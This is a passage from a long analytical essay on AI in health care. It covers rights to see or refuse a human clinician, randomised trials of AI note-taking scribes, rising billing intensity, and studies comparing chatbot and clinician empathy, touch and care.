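Both questions also omit how well the review works. The physicians in the planted-error trials often accepted wrong advice, and a person who knew that might find a final review less reassuring or decide that it adds little. Longer discussions could show which reaction people have. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, gave 159 people in Michigan a briefing on medical AI and several hours to discuss it. The participants saw benefits such as faster diagnosis, and wanted to know when AI was involved in their care and who was responsible for it.

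### A right to a human clinician, or to refuse one

In Pew Research Center's June survey, 63% of adults said they would like more say over whether AI is used in their care, and 53% felt they had little or none. A right to see a human clinician on request would be one way to give them more say.

A general right of that kind would be expensive. A service like g-AMIE's would no longer save physician time once 40% of patients asked for a full consultation. In a county with no psychiatrist, patients could not use the right unless the state paid for one. A more realistic law would limit the right to cases where software refuses a patient something, such as a prescription or an urgent appointment, where the patient is in danger, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse. It would also need to set a time limit for the clinician's response, because a patient who has run out of apixaban cannot wait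 six weeks for a call.

The case for the opposite right, to refuse a clinician and rely on AI, is stronger than the therapy laws reflect. Adults can already turn down medical treatment and follow advice from a book. Some have good reasons to prefer software, since 35% of chatbot users in Pew's survey ask about health matters they are uncomfortable talking about. A man who is ashamed of his drinking might tell a chatbot before a doctor, or tell only the chatbot.

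This right should also have limits. Refusing a clinician does not entitle anyone to prescription drugs. The state restricts them because they can do serious harm or, in the case of antibiotics, because overuse affects other people too. Children and people in immediate danger need more protection than a warning on the screen.

It must also be a real choice. If an insurer charges $5 for the chatbot and $150 for the therapist, a low-income patient who picks the chatbot has not really refused a human. Poorer people are less willing to use autonomous AI, although its supporters often appeal to the needs of people who can't afford a doctor. Pew found that 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills in some form, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Poorer people may suspect that they will get the software while richer patients keep the clinician.

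Patients can't use either right unless they know when AI is involved. In Pew's survey, 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 81% thought providers should tell them when AI makes a diagnosis. Rhode Island now requires providers to tell patients about AI that takes notes, but Mondaq's *Rhode Island Becomes First State To Require AI Scribe Disclosure* (2026) points out that the requirement does not cover AI that reads scans or advises on treatment.

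## AI note-taking and the time it saves

Rhode Island's disclosure law covers ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* cites an AMA survey in which 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or billing codes in 2026, up from 21% in 2024.

Eric Topol, the cardiologist who argued with Pranav Rajpurkar for separating roles in radiology, made a well-known case for this kind of software in his book *Deep Medicine* (2019). He thought AI could give clinicians back some of their time, and that patients would then get back the attention they had lost to paperwork and screens. The claim has three steps:

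1. The software saves clinicians time.
2. Clinicians keep that time, and nobody fills it with other work.
3. They spend it with patients.

### From the recording to the signed note

Suppose the 61-year-old woman sees her physician about her dizziness at a clinic that uses an AI scribe. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied a scribe like this at the University of Chicago in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*.

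1. The physician asks for permission to record and starts an app on her phone.
2. They talk as usual. The physician says her examination findings aloud, because the software can only hear.
3. The software turns the speech into text and drafts a note in the same four parts that g-AMIE uses.
4. After the visit the physician reads the draft, corrects it, moves it into the woman's record and signs it.

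The last step is essential because the software interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains that it can leave out some details, attribute others to the wrong person or make things up. If the woman mentions her sister's stroke, the draft might record it as her own.

### Three randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use one of two scribes or write notes as usual for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) randomly assigned clinicians at the University of Wisconsin to start using a scribe in one of three waves. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), volunteers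 at Duke tried two products in turn, so the trial had no comparison group without a scribe.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 160 |
| Products | DAX Copilot (Microsoft) and Nabla | Abridge | Two, unnamed |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | About 3 minutes a day less with one product than with the other |
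| Burnout | Scores about 7% better with either product | Share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% | Personal and work burnout fell with both products |

AI scribes save a little time. Physicians using Nabla cut 41 seconds from their average note, while those without a scribe cut 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That 23-second difference adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 notes. But the UCLA physicians used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits was probably larger. The saving was also larger in Wisconsin, where clinicians typically used Abridge for 71% of their notes.

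A large total can come from small savings per use. The Permanente Medical Group reported saving 15,000 hours in a year over 2.5 million uses of AI scribes, or about 22 seconds per use, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*.

Burnout improved more than would be expected from the time saved. Part of the improvement may come from clinicians knowing they had a new tool and wanting to like it. But an AI scribe can also make the work less tiring without making it much shorter, because the physician no longer has to remember the details of eight visits until she can type them up. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital took the software away. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* still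 rates the evidence as limited, partly because most studies tested the same two products, Abridge and DAX.

### Errors in the notes

The UCLA physicians reported one mild safety event and said that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. In Wisconsin, a sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but the trial team used an AI model to grade them, and an average can't show how many contained a dangerous mistake. National Law Review reports that the US Government Accountability Office found few independent studies of accuracy.

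Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, writes that these mistakes can be hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Omissions are especially hard to spot, as with g-AMIE's notes. If the draft left out that the woman had stopped taking one of her tablets, her physician might remember her saying so, but the next clinician to open the record would have no way to tell it was missing.

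Checking the notes also uses some of the time that the scribe saves. The physician who saves the most time may be the one who signs without reading, so a hospital that tracks only minutes saved could reward careless review. It could guard against this by having someone compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings. It would need to repeat the comparison because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the vendor can change the software without telling the hospital.

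### Where the saved minutes go

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the second step, though it was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the scribe group spent 16 minutes less on notes but only 13 minutes less on the health record as a whole. The researchers suggest that some of the time saved on notes went to other tasks, such as answering patients' messages or checking drafts.

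AI note-taking did not clearly reduce the time clinicians spent working outside scheduled hours. That time fell by about three minutes, a change that could be due to chance. In the Wisconsin trial, after-hours work did not change significantly once the researchers removed extreme values, and neither Duke product had a clear advantage on this measure.

Clinicians with scribes also saw about half a patient more per week, although none of the five health systems required them to book more. Suppose a clinician sees 27 patients a week, roughly the average for scribe users, in two eight-hour days. She would save about 27 minutes a week on patient records. Half an extra visit of average length would take about 17 of those minutes, leaving ten, or around 20 seconds per patient. The estimate is rough, since she might fit the extra patient into an empty slot, but it shows that extra visits can use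 up most of a small time saving.

Other reports range from no change in patient numbers to a large increase. Pearlman and colleagues found no change in the number of visits, their length or after-hours work. Their measure of visit length was too crude to detect a couple of extra minutes with the physician, because the typical appointment lasted more than an hour, probably including time in the waiting room. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge* reports that clinicians with scribes at FMOL Health saw 22% more patients. That figure comes from an executive at the health system, and the article mentions no comparison group.

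### Whether patients get more attention

An AI scribe could improve a visit without making it longer, because a physician who isn't typing can look at the patient. This is a more promising route to Topol's goal than saving minutes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-writing took 36% of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11% with one, but the visits did not become significantly shorter. Much of the freed time must have gone to something else, quite possibly the conversation.

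Most of the evidence from real visits is self-reported by clinicians. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians reported giving patients more focused attention after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said the time saved was far less than expected.

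Afshar and Baumann also describe interviews with 20 patients, who said their clinicians were more attentive and explained things more clearly. The researchers invited 856 people, so those who agreed may have had unusually good experiences or a particular interest in AI. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* claims that eye contact lasts longer, but Pearlman and colleagues' study at the same institution did not measure eye contact.

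UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a better test, which uses the UCLA trial. It analyzes routine surveys in which patients rate whether the physician listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The trial assigned scribes to physicians at random, so a difference in these ratings would be good evidence for the third step. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results. A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because physicians used the scribes in so few visits that the average might not show a real benefit.

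### Why scribes can raise medical bills

US clinics charge more for a complicated visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the charge. Suppose a physician discusses a patient's blood pressure, dizziness and recent kidney infection. If the physician writes the note herself at seven in the evening, she might mention only the blood pressure, and the clinic would bill for a simple visit. An AI scribe would record all three problems, and the clinic could bill for a complicated one. The insurer would then pay more for the same care.

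Futurism describes two other ways scribes raise spending. Some software prompts the physician to add a diagnosis that came up in conversation, and clinicians who see more patients send more bills.

Estimates of the extra revenue differ widely. Rotenstein and colleagues put it at $167 per clinician per month, including income from additional visits, and call this conservative. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per clinician per month. Results from a single system may not be typical, but there is little dispute that revenue has increased. Axios reports that insurers and healthcare providers in a Peterson working group agreed that coding intensity, the tendency to bill for more serious or complicated care, had risen.

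The most troubling evidence comes from hospital billing, where separate AI tools search records for conditions to add to a claim. At some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions with a code for anaemia after heavy bleeding rose from 4% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025, according to a Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Blood transfusions, a common treatment, barely increased. Auditors examined the hospital system with the steepest rise and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the criteria for the diagnosis. The insurers' association later estimated that rising coding intensity in hospitals had cost its member companies about $942 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*.

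These analyses come from insurers, who want to pay less, and they do not isolate the effect of AI, let alone of scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and says hospitals are treating older and sicker patients. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that billing companies blame the payment system instead of the software.

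Clinics' stronger reply is that their old notes were incomplete and they had been charging too little. The Wisconsin trial gives this some support. Researchers there scored how well notes supported the diagnoses on the final bill, using professional coders' judgements as the standard. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. But a note can support a bill and still list a condition that nobody treated. Insurers and clinics could settle many of these arguments by having independent clinicians check a random sample of the added diagnoses against medical criteria, as the auditors did for anaemia. If the diagnoses meet those criteria, the higher charge is legitimate under the existing rules, though patients may still pay for it through their premiums.

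### Who decides what the time is for

A physician who owns her practice can decide how to use 16 saved minutes, but an employed physician has less choice because her employer sets the number and length of her appointments. She can spend less of each visit looking at the screen, but she can't extend a 20-minute appointment to 25 minutes if the next patient is already waiting. An employer paid by the visit also has a financial reason to add appointments rather than lengthen them.

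Wisconsin's health system reported that it cut the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, who take notes remotely, from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. It planned to use the savings to cover a $2 million budget cut. Replacing a more expensive service is a sensible way to pay for AI note-taking software. However, the software may have saved little time for clinicians who switched from virtual scribes, because someone else was already writing their notes.

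Patients have almost no say in how AI note-taking is used. They can refuse to be recorded, but they can't ask for the time saved to be spent on them. Fewer than 10% refused at UCLA, and 22 people refused in the Wisconsin trial.

Employers currently decide how to use the time saved by AI scribes based on figures for note-writing time, visits, revenue and burnout, with very little evidence of how patients benefit. To get that evidence, a health system could give all its clinicians scribes, randomly assign half of them to longer appointments and half to one extra appointment a day, and compare patients' ratings, missed problems and waiting times. Longer appointments might not prove better, because the 16 minutes needed to give 16 patients an extra minute each could instead go to an appointment for someone who would otherwise have waited another month.

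## What the human touch in medicine consists of

In October 1926 Francis Peabody, a professor at Harvard Medical School, spoke to students about caring for patients. Older doctors were complaining that new graduates knew a great deal about disease but very little about looking after sick people, and he thought they had a point. According to Rabin and Rabin (1984), in *Francis Peabody's "The Care of the Patient"*, a colleague who was there noticed no unusual approval from the audience. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed the talk in March 1927, and it became a classic.

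In *The Care of the Patient*, Peabody (1927) described a man called Henry Jones, whom the hospital staff knew as the case of mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) in the second bed on the left. Large doses of digitalis failed to slow his heart because he was lying awake worrying about his wife and children. A physician helped him by explaining his condition, and a social worker helped by finding him a suitable job.

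Another patient, Mrs. Brown, felt sick whenever she ate. The staff tested her for an ulcer and gallstones, found neither, told her nothing was wrong and sent her home with a tonic. Her symptoms came back. Peabody called this a medical failure, and an unscientific one, because the staff had stopped looking for the cause once they had ruled out the diseases that interested them. He and many colleagues estimated that, excluding acute infections, about half their patients had symptoms with no adequate physical explanation.

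Peabody ended by saying that "the secret of the care of the patient is in caring for the patient". Much of his argument is about information. A doctor who knows about Henry's family can explain his pulse. Peabody told students to learn from nurses how to feed a patient and change a bed, because when formal questions have failed, patients often confide in someone who is doing them a small service. Software could collect some of this information by asking Henry what keeps him awake, but it could not change his bed, and whether it could care about him is a separate question.

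### Four meanings of the phrase

"The human touch" covers several things that usually occur together. Suppose the 61-year-old woman with the kidney infection wakes at 3 a.m., shaking with fever, and her nurse comes in.

- Expressed empathy is words or behaviour that the patient finds understanding and caring. The nurse says, "It's frightening to shake like that. It should ease once the medicine starts to work."
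- Felt concern is what the nurse herself feels. The woman's readings are acceptable and no alert has sounded, but the nurse is uneasy about her and goes back twenty minutes later.
- Physical contact is touch. The nurse takes the woman's wrist to count her pulse, notices that the skin is cold and damp, and keeps hold of her hand for a moment.
- Presence is time spent in the patient's company. The nurse sits by the bed until the shaking stops, saying very little.

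Any of these can occur without the others. A chatbot on the woman's phone could produce the nurse's two sentences. A worried nurse may be too tired to say anything kind, and a physiotherapist can turn a patient gently while thinking about something else. The woman's daughter can feel and express concern over a video call, but she can't hold her hand. Evidence that software does well on one of the four is therefore little evidence that it does well on the other three, and nearly all the experiments concern the first.

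### Experiments on expressed empathy

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) started the debate with an experiment reported in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They gave ChatGPT 195 patient questions that physicians had already answered on a public forum. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

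The physicians were unpaid and answering strangers online. Their answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211, ScienceAlert reported. An answer of 52 words has little room for sympathy after the medical advice. In a later study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathic than those of the surgical staff, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers asked ChatGPT for brief answers.

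*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots did significantly better in 13 of them, and the two exceptions both concerned dermatology. The researchers could pool results from 13 studies. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The pooled difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which Howcroft and colleagues equate to roughly two points on a ten-point scale. In a head-to-head comparison, a reader would find the chatbot's reply more empathic about 73% of the time.

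The average hides very large differences between the studies. In this selection, a positive number favours the chatbot.

| Human writers | Raters | Standardised mean difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | Laypeople and health professionals | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Physicians on a public forum (Ayers and colleagues) | Health professionals | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
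| Specialists on a German question-and-answer site | Patients and physicians | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Mental health professionals | A psychology student and an intern | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Rheumatologists, on lupus | Patients and rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Neurologists, on multiple sclerosis | Patients | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatologists | Laypeople and physicians | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

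The study of neurologists was the only one of the 15 to use a validated questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Most of the others used a single question, such as how empathetic the answer was on a scale from 1 to 5.

None of the raters, including the patients in the table, had asked the questions whose answers they were judging. In the German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the researchers gave patients packages of ten questions with two answers to each. They had told ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician and removed any phrase that revealed it was the writer.

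An onlooker can easily misjudge what a message means to the person who receives it. Suppose a doctor who has treated a woman's asthma for ten years writes, "Same as last spring. Double the inhaler, and ring me on Friday if you're still wheezing." A stranger might rate that message two out of five. The patient may find it more comforting than three paragraphs about how worrying breathlessness can be, because it shows that the doctor remembers her and expects to hear from her. Clinicians were answering their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies.

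All the comparisons were also of written text, so they leave out tone of voice, facial expression and everything else the nurse did at three in the morning. The patient actors who preferred Google's g-AMIE to clinicians for empathy had held the conversations themselves, but they were typing and weren't actually ill.

The studies give good evidence only that readers who don't know who wrote a reply tend to find a chatbot's wording more understanding than a busy clinician's. This suggests that AI can replicate the written expression of empathy, which casts doubt on the Topol Review, a 2019 report for the British government led by Eric Topol that called empathy and compassion an essential human skill AI can't replicate. Howcroft and colleagues go too far in inferring that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, since the studies didn't track what happened to anyone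 afterwards.

Newer models differ in how warmly they write. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged answers to health questions from Reddit. They agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were empathetic in more than 90% of ratings. GPT-5 scored below that level, but still above the replies from people whom Reddit identified as physicians.

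### The same words with a human label

Researchers in nearly all these studies hid who had written each reply, but a patient will often know or suspect who wrote it. Other experiments therefore vary what people believe about the author.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused the replies from Ayers's study. They labelled some replies correctly and switched the labels on others, so that some chatbot replies were attributed to a physician and some physicians' replies to a chatbot. People rated a reply as more empathic when they believed a physician had written it. The wording was the same under either label, so the difference must come from the belief.

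*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one "human" or "AI". Participants again found the replies labelled "human" more empathetic. The more strongly they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the lower they rated it. This raises a concern about Howcroft and colleagues' proposal that clinicians write the content of a message and AI then improve its tone. A patient who guesses that AI edited the message may discount its kindness, including any that the clinician put there herself.

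A third experiment asked people how heard they felt after receiving a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, and that they felt equally heard by AI and humans when every reply was correctly labeled.

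These results are consistent with each other. Perry and Cameron (2026), in *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*, call the gain in ratings from AI's wording the "AI Advantage" and the loss from an AI label the "AI Penalty". Suppose each effect is worth one point. If raters don't know who wrote the responses, AI wins by a point. If the wording is identical, the response labelled human wins by a point. If AI and human responses are both labelled accurately, they tie. A newspaper could report any of these results as the answer to whether machines are more empathic than people.

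Researchers are right to use blind comparisons to test a reply's wording and label experiments to test how readers' beliefs about who wrote it affect their ratings. A comparison with honest labels comes closest to what a patient would experience. But a rating of a reply can't show whether someone with kidney disease would still feel heard after two years of such messages, or would take her tablets more reliably.

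It is also unclear why people mark down messages labeled as coming from AI. They may simply be unused to the software, in which case the effect should fade, or they may value somebody choosing to spend time on them, in which case it should last. A study could test this by adding a third label, saying that a physician had sent a standard message that the clinic requires. If people marked that down as well, they would be reacting to the lack of personal concern rather than to the AI.

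For now, people given the choice tend to choose a human, even though they rate AI's empathy more highly. But the benefit of talking may depend less on the listener than this preference suggests. *Third-party evaluators* also cites research in which people disclosed their feelings in 25-minute conversations and benefited whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

### What touch does, and who or what can provide it

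Touch has measurable effects on health. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 137 studies and reviewed another 75, with a total of 12,966 people. Touch by robots or objects had physical benefits similar to those of touch by people, but smaller benefits for mental health. This comparison is indirect, because most of the studies tested one kind of touch against no touch, and a study of massage may differ from a study of a robot in many other ways.

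Individual experiments also suggest that touch comforts people more when it comes from a human. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) describes several, mostly from a review by Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues (2020), *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*. People found it more relaxing to hold a partner's hand than a rubber one, and they rated human touch as more comforting than a robot's even when the physical sensation was identical. When a small robot called Nao touched people's shoulders during a stressful film, they had lower heart rates than people it did not touch, but they felt no less distressed and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were no different. Up to 36% were uncomfortable with the robot's touch or would have preferred none.

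During the Covid-19 pandemic, some intensive care staff filled latex gloves with warm water and placed them in the hands of isolated patients. Wagner reports that the patients' blood pressure fell and their oxygen levels rose. Part of a hand's effect seems to come from warmth and pressure, which a glove can supply, and part from knowing that somebody is there. The researchers did not compare the glove with a real hand, which infection rules had made difficult.

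Patients do not always welcome human touch either. Wagner cites a review of 36 studies in which the same contact could reassure a patient or feel like control, depending on consent, culture, gender and the patient's preferences. If a woman has a history of assault, a doctor who starts to examine her abdomen without asking may lose her trust, even after an hour of kind conversation. Skilled touch includes noticing when a patient stiffens and stopping.

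Much of the touch in medicine is also diagnostic. When a doctor presses on a sore abdomen, she feels whether the muscles tighten and watches the patient's face as she lets go. Software can ask the patient to press his own abdomen and describe the pain, much as the video version of AMIE guides patients through an examination. But he doesn't know how hard to press or what a rigid abdomen feels like. In Kenya, the person using AI Consult was a trained clinical officer, who could hear the baby's heart murmur.

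Physical examination decides fewer diagnoses than its place in medical tradition might suggest. In the 1975 outpatient study mentioned earlier, Hampton and colleagues found it useful for only seven of their 80 patients, and laboratory tests for seven more. Scans have improved much since then, which probably reduces the share of diagnoses that depend on examination further. But those were outpatients whose doctors had time to think. A nurse who notices cold, damp skin may learn in two seconds that a patient is getting worse, before any laboratory results arrive.

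The effect of examination on trust is harder to establish. Mrs. Brown would plausibly be more willing to believe a doctor who had examined the place that hurt, since the examination would at least show that the doctor took her pain seriously. But the touch studies mostly measured stress, pain and mood, so they are weak evidence that an examination makes patients trust a diagnosis. A trial could test this by having doctors give the same reassurance, with and without an examination, to patients who don't medically need one.

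### What patients and nurses ask for

In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 transplant patients in Germany, often with a relative or friend, about software that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail. Fifteen patients were optimistic that AI could help them and their doctors, but 28 worried that it would make their care less personal. Some also thought AI might seem more attentive than a doctor who is short of time.

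*Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI* (Martínez-Martínez, Martínez-Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) brings together interviews and similar studies with 316 patients and professionals in primary care. One patient wanted a doctor who was "present with me in a conversation" and not looking at boxes on a screen, which an AI scribe might help with. A physician said that a computer's support has no meaning because the computer risks nothing emotionally. Another physician pointed out that someone who feels dreadful may prefer a consultation at home to an hour in a waiting room full of people coughing.

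Patients also want somebody to be responsible. People interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought that AI was objective about data but that it could not bear moral responsibility for a medical decision. Some said they would forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a machine's. In an experiment that Wagner describes, each patient considered a scenario with ordinary in-person care, AI overseen by a physician, or AI alone. Those who considered AI alone said they trusted the care less and were less willing to use it.

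Nurses say much the same about their own work. A nurse practitioner quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* said, "AI can support us, but it can't replace the empathy and understanding we provide." In *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Dagcan Sahin and Yildirim (2026) interviewed 14 students in Turkey who used AI for tasks ranging from care plans to summarising 500 pages of notes. The students still thought it could not replace empathy, eye contact or therapeutic touch. In *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 academic articles and found repeated claims that only a human physician can genuinely care for a patient.

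These opinions deserve some caution. The articles mostly assert, without testing it, that only humans can care, and nurses and physicians have jobs to protect. Most patients were predicting how they would feel about something they had not tried. When patients say "human touch", they often seem to mean the presence of a doctor who looks at them and has time. Patients ask for this presence most clearly, but it has the least evidence behind it, because none of the experiments on empathy or touch separates it from the words and contact that come with it. Patients whose appointments are already a hurried seven minutes also have less of this presence to lose.

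### The argument that care requires a person

Some philosophers think that software could not provide care even if patients liked it and it worked. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that human empathy in health care is irreplaceable in principle, so better engineering would not solve the problem. Wagner draws on their work but puts more weight on responsibility. Combined, their argument goes roughly like this:

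1. Caring for a patient means responding to his needs as they change, attending to him as a particular person, and being answerable for how one has understood and met those needs.
2. Doing this depends on felt concern. Someone who cares about a patient can't remain indifferent, so she keeps paying attention after the required tasks are finished.
3. Software can recognise distress and produce suitable words, but it feels nothing for the patient.
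4. Software can't be answerable. It feels no remorse, and it can't accept blame or set out to regain a patient's trust.
5. Software therefore can't take the place of a human carer, although it can help one.

Wagner offers the first premise as a working description of care, and anyone who defines care by its results will reject it. The second is a claim about psychology, supported by cases like the nurse who goes back after twenty minutes. Few people dispute the third for current systems. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into recognising another person's feelings, sharing them, and wanting to help. It says AI will probably be good at recognising feelings but does not share them or want to help.

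The fourth premise is true of the software but not of the people behind it. A manufacturer can accept liability, as the maker of the eye test does, and a clinic can name a nurse who answers for what its chatbot tells patients. Wagner accepts this. He does not object to AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable, only to AI that replaces them. His example is a program that contacts patients after they leave hospital, asks about pain, fever and tablets, reassures them, and passes on anything alarming. It may catch real problems, but no professional notices what a patient leaves out. If a named nurse read the answers and phoned anyone whose answers seemed odd, much of the objection would disappear.

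### Three difficult cases

Felt concern and answerability are clearly not enough for good care. A kind but incompetent doctor might worry about Henry Jones, sit with him every evening and readily take the blame for a mistake, but still give him too much digitalis, which is poisonous in excess, and fail to recognise the symptoms. Her being answerable mainly helps later patients, if somebody retrains her. Wagner can say that she fails as a carer too, because the care ethics he relies on lists competence among the qualities of a good carer. But then his argument only describes what a complete carer needs. It gives a patient with sepsis no reason to prefer a caring person to a more accurate machine, and most patients in that position would presumably choose accuracy.

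A skilled doctor might feel nothing for Henry and still act kindly. She knows that worry can raise a pulse, so she asks about his family, says the right things, calls the social worker, and explains her decisions if he complains. The second premise implies that she can't do this reliably, yet Henry gets almost everything that Peabody wanted for him. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care generally defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so people who say AI fails because it can't feel are holding it to a stricter standard than clinicians are held to.

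Defenders of the second premise could reply that felt concern makes good care more reliable, because the doctor who is acting may stop when she is tired and nobody is checking. That is a good reason to want clinicians who care, but it values the feeling for what it leads people to do. It also leaves only one firm difference between this doctor and an equally polite chatbot: she can answer for what she did. The case therefore weakens the part of the argument about feeling much more than the part about answerability.

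The third case is a patient who does not want to talk to a person. Suppose a young woman with diabetes has been skipping insulin to lose weight. She is too ashamed to tell her doctor, but she tells a chatbot because it can't think less of her. Two members of the public interviewed for *Cautious optimism* thought they might face less judgement from a machine, though another said that past trauma made some subjects hard to talk about at all. Anyone who can feel concern for this woman can also disapprove of her, so she wants to avoid the same quality that, on this argument, makes human care valuable.

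Wagner could say that the chatbot has helped the patient without caring for her, and the patient might agree and not mind. But skipping insulin can kill her, and her treatment won't change if the disclosure stays on her phone. Her preference is a strong reason to let her start with a machine, but a weak reason to leave her with nothing else. A good system would ask whether it may tell her diabetes nurse, and perhaps help her work out what to say.

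### Good effects and the problem of deception

A more direct reply to Montemayor and Wagner is that patients need to feel better, sleep and take their medicines, and it does not matter where the help comes from, just as it does not matter that a painkiller cannot care. *In praise of empathic AI* adds that human empathy is genuine but takes effort, so people tire of it and avoid giving it, especially to strangers and members of other groups. AI seems able to express empathy reliably and impartially at any hour. The article concedes that someone who gets unconditional support from software may become self-centred without other people to disagree with them.

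Critics reply that the good effects may depend on deceiving the patient. Montemayor and colleagues use the term "empathy*" for a performance that stirs a patient's emotions with no concern behind it. They compare AI systems that do this to psychopaths, who can read people's feelings without caring about them, and warn that patients may come to trust something that can't return their trust. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a chatbot, unlike a psychopath, probably has no interests of its own. But the company that runs the chatbot does have interests, and could use a patient's trust to sell her something.

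Software that writes to patients can deceive them in two ways, which have different remedies. A clinic may let a patient believe that her doctor wrote a message when software did, and it can fix this by telling her. The software may also tell her "I've been so worried about you", which is false even if she knows she is talking to software. The developer could prevent this by having the software avoid claiming to have feelings. It could instead say "Three nights without sleep would wear anyone down", which expresses understanding and is true whoever says it.

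Telling people that they are dealing with software might make it less effective, and the label experiments are the best evidence of how much. People felt equally heard by AI and humans when all the labels were correct, which suggests that much of the benefit survives disclosure, at least in a brief exchange. If comfort depended entirely on believing that a person cares, the argument from the software's good effects would fail, because those effects would require a lie. People who knew that a robot was touching them, however, did get less comfort from it.

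*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes the sensible middle position that different uses of AI need different kinds of empathy. A program that reminds a patient to take his tablets needs to be polite and clear. In psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, some writers argue that patients must sense real motivation and feeling in the person treating them. Patients in these settings who feel cared for tend to do better, but feeling cared for may not be the cause, since patients who are doing well may also think better of their doctors. If it is the cause, a patient with a failing kidney has more to lose from an automated service than one who needs tablet reminders, even if both get the same accurate advice in the same warm tone.
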